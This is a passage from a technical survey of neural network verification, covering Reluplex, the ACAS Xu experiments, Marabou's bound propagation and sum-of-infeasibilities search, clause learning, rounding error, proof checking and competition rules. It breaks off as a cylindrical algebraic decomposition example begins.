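In their published example, the question is whether an input from 0 to 1 can produce an output from 0.5 to 1. They describe the network's output as identical to its input, but the equations they print, b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, compute |x|. The identity would need y = f₁ − f₂. The two functions agree for x ≥ 0, so the discrepancy does not affect the example. The printed equations define the small network of queries A and B. The example's ranges lie within those of query A, so any solution to the example is also a solution to query A.

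To put the equations into simplex form, the solver adds three variables whose bounds are both 0:

- a₁ = b₁ − x
- a₂ = b₂ + x
- a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂

These are the initial basic variables, and every value starts at 0.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ = 0 |
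| Pivot a₃ with f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ = ReLU(b₁) |
| Repair b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ = 0 |
| Pivot a₁ with x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ = 0 |
| Pivot a₂ with b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

After each pivot, the solver moves the variable that has just become non-basic back to 0. The final row shows the counterexample x = 0.5, which the solver finds after three pivots, one repair and no case split.

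The solver makes the repair backwards through the network. It first sets the output it needs, then adjusts the hidden neuron to match, and then looks for an input that produces that neuron's value. A good guess at this stage can make the search over phases unnecessary.

Repairs alone cannot settle query B, because it has no solution. If the solver does not tighten any bounds, it might proceed as follows. Simplex starts with x = 0 and f₁ = 0.5, which breaks the left ReLU. The first repair sets b₁ to 0.5, which moves x to 0.5, but then y must be at least 1, so simplex raises f₁ to 1. The second repair moves x to 1, and simplex raises f₁ to 1.5. The third sets b₁ to 1.5, but x cannot exceed 1, so simplex moves b₁ back to 1. The solver can then only repeat the third repair, and it splits after the fifth repair.

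If b₁ ≥ 0, the input x is at least 0, so b₂ is at most 0 and the right ReLU is inactive. If b₁ ≤ 0, the right ReLU is active. Both cases lead to the same contradictions as before, so one split is enough.

### How tighter bounds remove splits

The last step relied on a bound on one ReLU that followed from a bound on another. Reluplex computes such bounds from the rows of its tableau, in the same way as other simplex-based solvers.

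For instance, the tableau at the end of the published example contains the row

b₂ = −b₁ + a₁ + a₂

Both a₁ and a₂ are 0. If the solver has established b₁ ≥ 0.2, this row gives b₂ ≤ −0.2, so the right ReLU must be inactive. The original tableau has no row containing both b₁ and b₂. The pivots created one, so pivoting can produce useful bounds even when it does not lead to a solution.

General solvers tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time, but tighter bounds can fix a ReLU, which can halve the remaining search. Katz and colleagues tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and went through the whole tableau every few thousand pivots. They found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the others. For a network with 300 ReLUs, this would mean about 30 splits along a branch of the search.

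They also describe a shortcut for finding counterexamples. If b can fall only slightly below zero, say to −0.001, the solver can raise its lower bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution it then finds also solves the original query. An UNSAT answer doesn't settle the original query, because the solver has excluded some allowed values of b.

### The ACAS Xu experiments

The ACAS Xu networks approximate a table that the collision avoidance system would otherwise have to store. The table takes more than 2 GB, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware, while the networks take less than 3 MB. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes as input the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict,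 weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead used Reluplex to check ten properties over whole regions of inputs. The table gives some of their 2017 results, and each time is the total for all the networks in that row.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time (seconds) | Splits |
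|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, slow intruder, the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1500 | 41 | holds | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
| 1, remaining networks | 4 | timeout | – | – |
| 3: for an approaching intruder straight ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4: the same for a slower intruder straight ahead that is moving away | 42 | holds | 12,475 | 23,940 |
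| 7: with large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| 8: with large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | fails | 40,102 | 116,697 |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took almost 110 hours in total, with an average of about 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits per network. On average, the deepest branch contained 47 nested splits. The total number of splits was tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁰ possible phase combinations, but the proofs were still slow for networks of 300 ReLUs. Reluplex could not decide property 7, which covers nearly the whole input space and so leaves many ReLUs unstable.

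Two of the failures show that the importance of a counterexample depends on the property. Property 2 states that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory for a distant, slow intruder, and it failed on 35 of 36 networks. The developers decided this was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. But the counterexample to property 8 revealed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

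Reluplex's running time can grow sharply with the size of the input region. In robustness tests on one of the networks, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 per input around one test point altered the advisory. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took 14,560 seconds, more than 2,400 times as long.

Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once. This requires two copies of the network, with the inputs of one constrained to be close to those of the other. The query has twice as many ReLUs and is not restricted to a small input region, and Reluplex could prove the property only for small networks.

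### What the comparison with general solvers shows

Before these experiments, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial solver for LP and MILP problems. They ran eight simple queries on two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Each query checked whether a particular output could reach a given value.

| Solver | Queries solved | Times for solved queries (seconds) |
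|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 each |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSAT | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |

The result supports Katz and colleagues' main point that general solvers, given a straightforward encoding, could not handle networks of this size in 2017. But part of the gap between the SMT solvers and Reluplex may come from the arithmetic rather than the treatment of ReLUs. The SMT solvers used exact fractions, whereas Reluplex used floating-point numbers, and Katz and colleagues estimate that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower.

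Gurobi also uses floating-point numbers, but its encoding put it at a disadvantage. Katz and colleagues used a single very large constant M instead of proper bounds for each neuron, and they left out the constraint f ≥ b. The encoding is exact once the solver has chosen a phase, but its relaxation is very loose before that. With M = 1000, for example, a ReLU with b = 1 could have any output from 0 to about 500. Gurobi can tighten some constraints before it starts, so it is hard to say how much the encoding mattered. Its logs show that it solved queries quickly if they needed no case split and ran out of time on all the others, which is consistent with a loose relaxation.

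All eight queries were also satisfiable, so they tested how fast a solver finds a solution, which Reluplex's repairs are good at, and not how fast it proves that none exists. Running the network on many sampled inputs might have solved some of them too, but the comparison did not include this. The long UNSAT proofs on the ACAS Xu properties are better evidence that Reluplex could verify networks, although Katz and colleagues did not run the other solvers on them.

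Later work with Gurobi suggests that the encoding was part of the problem. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, has an optional mode that first computes bounds for all neurons and then gives the whole query to Gurobi as a MILP. Its developers added this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own solver do well on different queries.

### Marabou computes bounds before simplex

Marabou began in 2019 as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers have since replaced most of the tool's main parts, including the Reluplex procedure.

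Marabou differs from Reluplex most in using the network's structure. Reluplex had only a list of equations and derived bounds from whichever rows the pivots produced. Marabou works out which neurons belong to which layer. It propagates bounds from the inputs to the outputs before the search and again after every case split, and passes them to simplex. If the bounds fix a ReLU's phase, simplex receives a linear equation for that ReLU, and the search doesn't have to split on it.

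The simplest form of bound propagation uses intervals. In the small network, x lies between −1 and 1, so b₁ and b₂ do too. Then f₁ and f₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This upper bound is twice the true maximum because the calculation treats f₁ and f₂ as independent, although both depend on x.

Marabou's default method, known as DeepPoly or CROWN, uses linear expressions instead. It substitutes the upper sides of the two triangles into y = f₁ + f₂. As in the relaxed LP for query B, x cancels and the upper bound is exactly 1, but the method finds this bound without solving an LP. If the user has an external solver, Marabou can tighten the bounds further with LPs or MILPs.

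Marabou's simplex engine also handles case splits faster now because it writes the phases of a ReLU as bounds on variables already in the tableau, as Dutertre and de Moura's design allows. A split no longer requires new equations or a stored copy of the tableau. Wu and colleagues found that this change cut the engine's running time by more than 50%. A better data structure also made the bound propagation before the search about 60 times faster.

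### Minimising the sum of infeasibilities

Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, and each repair can undo an earlier one. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) introduces DeepSoI, which replaces these local repairs with a single measure of how far an assignment is from satisfying all the ReLUs and tries to reduce it to zero. The idea comes from the version of simplex that minimises the total amount by which variables violate their bounds.

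A suitable measure of one ReLU's violation is the smaller of f and f − b. Neither can be negative in the triangle relaxation, because f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b. The smaller is 0 exactly when f = 0 or f = b, which means the ReLU holds. The sum over all ReLUs is therefore 0 if and only if the assignment describes an actual run of the network.

An LP can't minimise "the smaller of two terms" directly, because that choice makes the problem non-convex. It can minimise a sum with one term fixed in advance for each ReLU, either f − b for an active ReLU or f for an inactive one. If the minimum is 0, the LP's solution satisfies every ReLU. If not, the procedure can switch some of the terms at random and solve another LP, starting from the previous solution.

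In query A, suppose the first guess is that both ReLUs are active. The sum is

(f₁ − x) + (f₂ + x) = y

and its minimum is 0.5, because the query requires y ≥ 0.5. If the procedure changes the right ReLU to inactive, the sum becomes

(f₁ − x) + f₂ = y − x

This is 0 at x = 0.5, y = 0.5, which is a genuine counterexample.

In query B, the minimum is 0.5 for every choice of phases. A positive minimum rules out that choice of phases, but a random search is not guaranteed to try all the others, so Marabou still needs case splits to prove that a query is UNSAT. DeepSoI helps choose the splits because the solver can record how strongly each ReLU affects the sum and split on the one with the greatest effect.

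In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu and colleagues state that DeepSoI provably converges to a solution if one exists, and that it consistently outperformed Reluplex in their experiments. DeepSoI is now Marabou's default procedure between case splits. It keeps Reluplex's central idea, which is to allow ReLU constraints to be violated temporarily in the hope of finding a solution without choosing every phase in advance.

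### Parallel search and measured speed

Case splits produce independent queries, so several processors can work on them at once. In its split-and-conquer mode, Marabou divides the query among its workers and divides the hard parts again when a worker becomes free. By default, it divides the input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs and splits on ReLUs otherwise. For the small network, dividing the input range at 0 gives two queries with no unstable ReLUs. Another mode runs the same query on every processor with different random choices, which can help because DeepSoI's performance depends partly on chance.

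Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version of the tool on 745 queries from four applications. The queries concerned loops in a robot's navigation, haze in photographs of traffic signs, activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks, and explanations for the decisions of a digit classifier. Each version had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and an hour per query, and neither used an external solver.

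Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as the early version on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. For one robot, the early version failed to settle five UNSAT queries within an hour each, while Marabou 2.0 proved them unsatisfiable in 6 to 14 minutes.

Results on satisfiable queries varied more. One query took 1,763 seconds with the early version and half a second with the new one, but another went from 0.4 seconds to 36. A solver can find a counterexample almost immediately if it happens to search the right case early, whereas an UNSAT proof has to cover every case.

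The comparison measures all the changes together, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from DeepSoI and how much from better bounds or faster backtracking. The early version already had a form of symbolic bound propagation, so the figures understate the improvement over the original Reluplex.

Case splitting can handle a network in a loop if the number of steps is fixed, as the robot queries show. Each query contains k copies of the controller, connected by equations for the robot's movement, and requires the final state to equal the initial one. A solution is a state from which the robot will repeat the same k steps forever. Marabou found such cycles where gradient-based methods had found none, and researchers later observed cycles of this kind in a real robot.

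Marabou was also used to verify Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. The property to be proved was that users cannot get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved this for the great majority of the job profiles tested and found violations for some of the rest.

Marabou still combines bound propagation, convex optimisation and case splits, and runs on ordinary processors, according to the team's description in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). In the 2023 competition, according to Wu and colleagues, Marabou solved 594 queries and came second to α,β-CROWN, which used graphics processors and solved 721. The gap was larger on big networks, where bound propagation takes up more of the time and graphics processors do it much faster.

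### Reluplex on the last layers of an image classifier

*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses the original Reluplex, but applies it to convolutional networks. The first layers of such a network extract features from an image. Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at every position, and pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small window. Fully connected layers then classify the image from these features.

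Their method runs Reluplex only on the fully connected part. It takes the features of a correctly classified image, allows each to change by up to δ, and checks whether the classification can change. If Reluplex finds a counterexample, the method works backwards through the earlier layers to construct an image with those features. The values after each ReLU are known at this point, so inverting a convolutional layer requires only an LP. If the LP has no solution, the method discards the counterexample as spurious.

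Xu and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For one image of a 6, Reluplex proved that changing features by up to 0.2 could not alter the classification, but with changes of up to 0.3 the network could mistake it for a 5. They generated 200 misclassified images for each of three digits and used half to retrain the network. Accuracy on the other half rose from 0% to 99.65%, and accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed.

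This is useful for generating training data, but it does not verify the image classifier. The UNSAT result at δ = 0.2 covers all images whose features stay within 0.2 of the original ones, but the method does not rule out a tiny pixel change that moves the features further. Conversely, the constructed image has the desired features but may differ from the original in many pixels, so it may not be a counterexample to robustness in the usual sense.

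The step that inverts pooling can also fail, because it lowers every value in a window that exceeds the new maximum but never raises one. If a window contains 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the new maximum should be 4, the step correctly returns 1, 1, 4 and 4. If the new maximum should be 7, it leaves the window unchanged, and the maximum remains 6. The resulting image then lacks the features that Reluplex found, so one has to run the network on it to check whether it is misclassified.

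A verifier does not need to treat these layers separately. With fixed weights, a convolution is an affine map, and pooling can use the identity

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

repeated for larger windows. Even the original Reluplex could therefore accept the entire network as a single query about the pixels, although each pooling window would add several ReLUs to the search. Marabou accepts both kinds of layer directly.

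## Learned clauses, rounding error and checkable proofs

When simplex refutes a branch of the search, the multipliers in its Farkas certificate show which ReLU phases caused the contradiction, and the solver can use this to rule out other branches. The certificate is also a proof that a separate program can check.

### From a certificate to a conflict clause

Suppose the small network has a second output, z = ReLU(x + 0.2), which query B does not mention. This ReLU is unstable because x + 0.2 ranges from −0.8 to 1.2. By bad luck, a solver might split on it first and then on the left ReLU.

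Take the branch where the extra ReLU and the left ReLU are both active. An active left ReLU means that b₁ ≥ 0 and that the difference d₁ = f₁ − b₁ is 0. Since b₂ = −b₁, it also follows that b₂ ≤ 0, so the right ReLU is inactive and f₂ ≤ 0. Write s for y − x, which query B requires to be at least 0.5. The network's equations then combine to

d₁ + f₂ − s = 0

but the bounds d₁ ≤ 0, f₂ ≤ 0 and s ≥ 0.5 keep the left-hand side at or below −0.5.

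The solver now traces each of these bounds to its origin. The bound on s is part of the query. The bound on d₁ comes from the decision to make the left ReLU active. The same decision gives b₁ ≥ 0, which implies b₂ ≤ 0 and therefore the bound on f₂. None of these bounds depends on the extra ReLU. The solver can therefore record "the left ReLU is inactive" as a conflict clause, a condition on the phases that every solution of the query must meet.

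A symmetric argument refutes the branch with the left ReLU inactive and gives the clause "the left ReLU is active". No solution can satisfy both clauses, so the solver returns UNSAT after refuting two branches. A solver without clause learning would backtrack, set the extra ReLU to inactive, and refute the same two branches again. Every irrelevant split near the top of a search tree can double the work in this way.

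SAT solvers, which decide formulas with only true-or-false variables, have relied on this kind of learning since the 1990s. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) brings it to neural networks with a verifier of the same name. The verifier connects Marabou, as the theory solver, to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver that makes the Boolean decisions and stores the clauses. Whenever Marabou refutes a branch, PICID traces the certificate's bounds as above and passes the resulting clause to CaDiCaL. According to Isac and colleagues, earlier methods for finding short clauses either required solving an LP repeatedly or were not part of a DPLL(T) search.

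NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, also learns clauses in a DPLL(T) search, but its theory solver relies mainly on abstraction, propagating bounds after each decision. If a bound fixes the phase of another ReLU, NeuralSAT records which decisions led to that phase. If the bounds on the output rule out every solution, it follows the records back from the conflict to a set of decisions and learns a clause that excludes that combination.

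On query B, NeuralSAT's records trace back to the single decision about the left ReLU, so it learns the same clause as PICID. Isac and colleagues note that NeuralSAT's approximate methods make it significantly faster but are harder to justify in a detailed proof.

α,β-CROWN uses clauses in the form of linear inequalities. With the binary variables z₁ and z₂ of the MILP encoding, the clause that forbids "left active, right inactive" becomes

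z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0

which only the forbidden combination violates. Because the inequality is linear, the verifier can add it to its relaxation.

### Carrying conflicts over to related queries

Users often run a verifier on many similar queries. For example, a program searching for the largest change that leaves a classification intact tries one radius after another, and each radius is a new query about the same network. Verifiers normally discard everything they learned from the previous query.

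Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, work out when a verifier can reuse clauses learned in one query in a later one. One query refines another if both concern the same network and the first query's input and output sets lie inside the second's. Any combination of phases that is impossible in the larger query is then also impossible in the smaller one. But a combination that is impossible in the smaller query may be possible in the larger one. For example, the right ReLU of the small network can never be active on inputs from 0.2 to 1, but it can be on inputs from −1 to 1. A search over radii can therefore pass clauses only from larger radii to smaller ones.

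Their version of Marabou loads the inherited clauses into a SAT solver at the start of each query. At each search node, after ordinary bound propagation, the SAT solver checks whether the phases chosen so far violate a clause or force further phases. In its basic form, a recorded clause lists every decision on the refuted branch, so it may be longer than the clauses that PICID extracts from certificates.

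The task in the first experiment was to find the robustness radius of each of 1,000 MNIST images to a precision of 0.001. Reusing clauses cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35, and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185 of the 1,000. On average, there were 107 conflicts per task, but inherited clauses led to only about eight pruned branches or forced phases. Even these few can save a lot of time if they occur high in the search tree.

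The gain was larger when the verifier split the input set of a hard query into smaller pieces, because each piece refines the query it came from. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 491 queries from the training of a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speedup.

Reuse helped least in a third task, which looks for a small set of pixels sufficient to determine the classification of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts that a later query could reuse. On those 70, reuse reduced the average set from 848.5 pixels to 844.2.

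### Lookahead lemmas

All these clauses come from branches that the solver has already spent time refuting. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for similar facts before the search begins. Their method takes each unstable ReLU in turn, fixes it first as active and then as inactive, and does a quick round of bound tightening each time. This can produce two kinds of fact:

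- If one phase leads to a contradiction, the ReLU must be in the other phase.
- If one phase fixes the phase of a second ReLU, the method records an implication between the two.

On query B, making the left ReLU active leads to a contradiction, and so does making it inactive. The method therefore refutes the query before any search.

The two trials also give better bounds on the small network's output y, which lies between 0 and 1 in either phase of the left ReLU. One of the phases must hold, so these bounds always apply. Plain interval propagation gave an upper bound of 2.

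During the search, a SAT solver combines the recorded facts to prune branches, and the method also uses them to shorten conflict clauses. Suppose the solver has learned that "left active, right inactive, extra active" is impossible. The implication "left active forces right inactive" makes the middle condition redundant, and dropping it gives a shorter clause that prunes more branches. When the search fixes more phases for the whole query, the method repeats its trials with the tighter bounds.

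Davis and Wu added this to Marabou, with PICID's clause learning already switched on, and to α,β-CROWN, with its own learned inequalities.

| Verifier and benchmark | UNSAT proved before | UNSAT proved with lookahead | Timeouts before | Timeouts with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 40 | 15 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 | 137 | 122 | 85 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP (text) | 242 | 266 | 238 | 235 |
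| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 9 | 8 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 18 | 16 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 35 | 33 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 26 | 22 |

The largest gain, on MNIST, was 34%, although the trials took 19% of the running time there. α,β-CROWN gained much less. On CNN-B-Adv, it needed 2,652 search nodes on average instead of 9,096, but because it handles nodes very quickly, the average time for a proof fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

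The method found fewer counterexamples on SafeNLP, where SAT answers fell from 596 to 575. Davis and Wu attribute this to search order, since the lookahead facts may make the solver reach the branch with a counterexample later.

### How rounding can make a verifier wrong

An UNSAT answer comes without a counterexample that a user could test, so the user has to trust the solver, including its arithmetic.

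Exact arithmetic would remove rounding error. Simplex only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, so if the weights are fractions, every number in its tableau is a fraction too. But the numerators and denominators can grow with each pivot. Adding 1/3 and 1/7 gives 10/21, and after thousands of such steps a single coefficient may have hundreds of digits. Most neural network verifiers therefore use floating-point numbers, which take up a fixed amount of memory. In double precision, the computer rounds the result of each operation to about 16 significant digits.

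A small rounding error can turn SAT into UNSAT. If query A required y ≥ 1 instead of y ≥ 0.5, its only solutions would be x = 1 and x = −1. If rounding then reduced the largest possible y to 0.9999999999999999, the solver would find no solution and certify a false property. Pivoting can also magnify errors. If a coefficient should be 0 but rounding has left it at 10⁻¹⁷, pivoting on it divides the row by 10⁻¹⁷.

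Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots. It substituted the current values of the variables into the original equations, which they should always satisfy, and added up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded a threshold, Reluplex rebuilt its tableau from the original one with a short series of pivots. Fewer pivots mean less rounding, so the rebuilt tableau is usually more accurate.

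Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct answer. The rebuilding uses floating-point numbers, and the check covers only the solver's state at that moment. Between two checks, an inaccurate row can produce a wrong bound, and the solver may use that bound to discard a branch that contains a solution before the next check.

Rounding errors can make a complete verifier give wrong answers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found altered images that changed a trained network's answer, although a complete verifier had declared the network robust to those changes. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues showed that a network's designer can exploit rounding to hide bad behaviour from a complete verifier. Both studies deliberately searched for failures, so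 they do not show how often failures occur in ordinary use. But Isac and colleagues note that leading verifiers also sometimes give wrong answers on standard benchmarks, and software bugs, as well as rounding, may cause such errors.

### Proof trees

A verifier that uses floating-point numbers can still be trustworthy if it produces a proof that another program checks. Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022. The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each inner node is a case split with one child for each phase, and each leaf contains a Farkas certificate that refutes its branch. For query B, the tree needs only one split, on the left ReLU, and two leaves.

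A Farkas certificate can justify only what follows from linear equations and bounds. In query B, the step from b₂ ≤ 0 to f₂ ≤ 0 relies on the ReLU, so the proof records steps like this as lemmas. Each lemma contains multipliers that prove the starting bound, here b₂ ≤ 0, and names the ReLU rule that gives the new bound. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Solvers also derive many bounds from linear equations alone, often thousands in one run of simplex. Storing a separate proof of each would take too much memory, and most of these bounds never contribute to a contradiction. For each variable, Marabou instead keeps one list of multipliers for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound. When it tightens a bound, it combines the lists for the bounds it used into a new list that derives the tighter bound directly from the query, the case splits and the lemmas.

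The checker goes through the tree and confirms that:

- the constraints at the root match the query;
- the two children of every split cover both phases of a ReLU;
- every lemma follows from a permitted rule;
- the certificate at every leaf gives a contradiction.

This requires no search and no division, so the checker can be much simpler than the verifier.

Isac and colleagues tested the system on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou found 113 to be UNSAT. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof took about a third as long as solving the query. However, Marabou ran without some of its bound-tightening methods because proof production did not yet support them, so the 5.7% figure may understate the full slowdown.

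Of more than 1.46 million leaves, 77 failed the check, spread over 16 queries. Isac and colleagues passed these leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic, and it proved each of them UNSAT in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers had therefore been right, even though rounding had probably spoiled some of its certificates. The experiment suggests using a fast floating-point solver to break a query into small pieces, and an exact solver only for the few pieces whose certificates fail.

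### Making proofs smaller

Proof trees can become very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 302,000 certificates for leaves and lemmas per proof on the ACAS Xu queries used for comparison. With a limit of 16 GB, the proof-producing version of Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries.

The solver records lemmas before it can determine whether they will be needed, so many are unnecessary. After the solver refutes a leaf, the new method traces which lemmas the leaf's certificate uses, which lemmas those depend on, and so on. After finishing part of the tree, the solver can delete the lemmas there that no certificate used. PICID builds its conflict clauses with the same tracing procedure.

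A second step removes lemmas that a certificate uses but does not need. In query B, the bounds kept d₁ + f₂ − s at or below −0.5, and this required the lemma f₂ ≤ 0. Without the lemma, f₂ could be as large as 1 and the limit would be 0.5, so there would be no contradiction. If the query instead required y ≥ x + 1.5, the limit would be −1.5 with the lemma and −0.5 without it. Both are negative, so the solver could drop the lemma. For each certificate, the method removes lemmas in order of contribution, smallest first, as long as the contradiction remains.

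At a leaf, the algorithm as printed removes a lemma even when this brings the limit to exactly 0, which eliminates the contradiction. A strict inequality fixes this.

On ACAS Xu, the two steps together reduced the average proof by 82.5%, to about 53,000 certificates. The average checking time fell from 66 to 8 seconds, while the time to solve a query and write its proof rose from 266 to 295 seconds. Across six benchmarks, Isac and colleagues report that their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster. They also report that it added 7% to 20% to the verification time, although a few benchmarks ran slightly faster.

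The simplest version of Marabou, which traced dependencies without the second step, did best under the memory limit. It solved 107 UNSAT queries on ACAS Xu and never ran out of memory. The version with the second step solved 104, and the original solved 82.

### A standard format and an exact checker

A checker written by a verifier's developers may contain mistakes. PICID therefore writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and Carcara, an independent program that calculates with exact fractions, checks them. CaDiCaL's part of the proof shows that the case splits cover every possibility, and Marabou's certificates justify the clauses about the network.

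Before writing a certificate, Marabou tests whether the multipliers give a contradiction. If they do not, it marks a hole in the proof, which an exact solver can later try to fill. Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of the proofs passed their checks. PICID wrongly returned UNSAT on one query. The answer alone looked the same as a correct UNSAT, but the proof showed which steps might have caused the error.

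NeuralSAT can also produce proofs, but they are more compact, leave out more details and use their own format. Its checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect the check too.

Marabou simplifies the query before the search starts, and neither its own proofs nor PICID's justify this step. If the simplification contains a mistake, Carcara could accept a correct proof about the wrong query. Carcara is also not formally verified, although other software can translate Alethe proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small trusted core. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for neural network proofs, and it is limited to small networks because it does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use.

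### Counterexamples near the boundary

Rounding also complicates the checking of SAT answers, because a counterexample can lie so close to the boundary of a constraint that programs differ on whether it satisfies the constraint. If two tools in the annual verification competition give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation must provide a valid counterexample. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

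Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the question. Suppose query A allowed only inputs from −0.49995 to 0.49995. The output could then never reach 0.5, so the query would be UNSAT. But the input 0.50001 is 0.00006 outside the range and gives an output above 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could prove the property, another could submit this input as a counterexample, and the competition would have to accept both.

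The 2026 competition allows no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and compare the result with the constraints on the output. There are two ways to get full points:

- If the output meets the constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered UNSAT gets the penalty.
- If the output misses the constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate class, "correct with tolerance". It earns full points but does not count as evidence against tools that answered UNSAT.

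The separate class protects tools that find a real counterexample whose output ONNX Runtime rounds to the wrong side of the boundary. It also lets contradictory answers both earn full points. In the modified query A, the input 0.49995 is permitted and gives an equal output, which is within 10⁻⁴ of 0.5. A tool that submitted that input would get full points, and so would a tool that correctly answered UNSAT.

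ONNX Runtime rounds too, so a counterexample that passes the exact test could still be invalid over the real numbers. Ladner and colleagues therefore call the rule a compromise. It makes results reproducible, but whether a borderline counterexample counts as valid still depends on the implementation.

### From the real numbers to the deployed network

Even an exact proof applies only to the network as computed with real numbers. The deployed network rounds the result of each operation, so its output can depend on the order of the operations. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neuron may add hundreds of terms, and different processors or software libraries may add them in different orders.

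Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity examine this gap in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). Some verifiers round their bounds outwards to guarantee that they contain the exact output over the real numbers. They show that these bounds need not contain the output that the deployed network computes. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. As with the earlier attacks, these networks were designed to cause failures, and an ordinary trained network may never behave this way.

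A proof over the real numbers can still cover the deployed network if it leaves enough margin for rounding error. In the ACAS Xu property from the first section, the score must stay below 1500. If rounding changes the score by at most 1, it is enough to prove that the exact score stays below 1499. A second proof is needed to bound the rounding error for every permitted input and for every order and precision of operations that the aircraft's computer might use.

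## Cylindrical algebraic decomposition and its successors

Case splits work on ReLU networks because the query becomes linear once every ReLU has a fixed phase. A query that contains x² or xy can stay nonlinear in every case. Simplex cannot decide such a query, but Collins's cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) can. CAD divides the space of all the variables into cells where no polynomial in the query changes sign, so it needs to test only one sample point from each cell.

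Testing one point per cell is enough because a constraint such as p > 0 depends only on the sign of p. If every polynomial has a constant sign (positive, negative or zero) on a cell, then each constraint has the same truth value throughout the cell, as does any combination of constraints with "and", "or" and "not". A sample point that satisfies the query is a solution. If no sample point does, the query is UNSAT, because the cells cover the whole space.

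With one variable, the cells are easy to find. The two roots of x² − 2, for example, divide the line into five cells, which are the two roots and three open intervals. With more variables, the boundaries are curves and surfaces, and CAD eliminates one variable at a time until only one remains. The result is cylindrical, meaning that the cells in the plane form vertical stacks, one above each cell of the x-axis.

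### A worked example in the plane

Take the query

x² + y² < 1 and xy > ½

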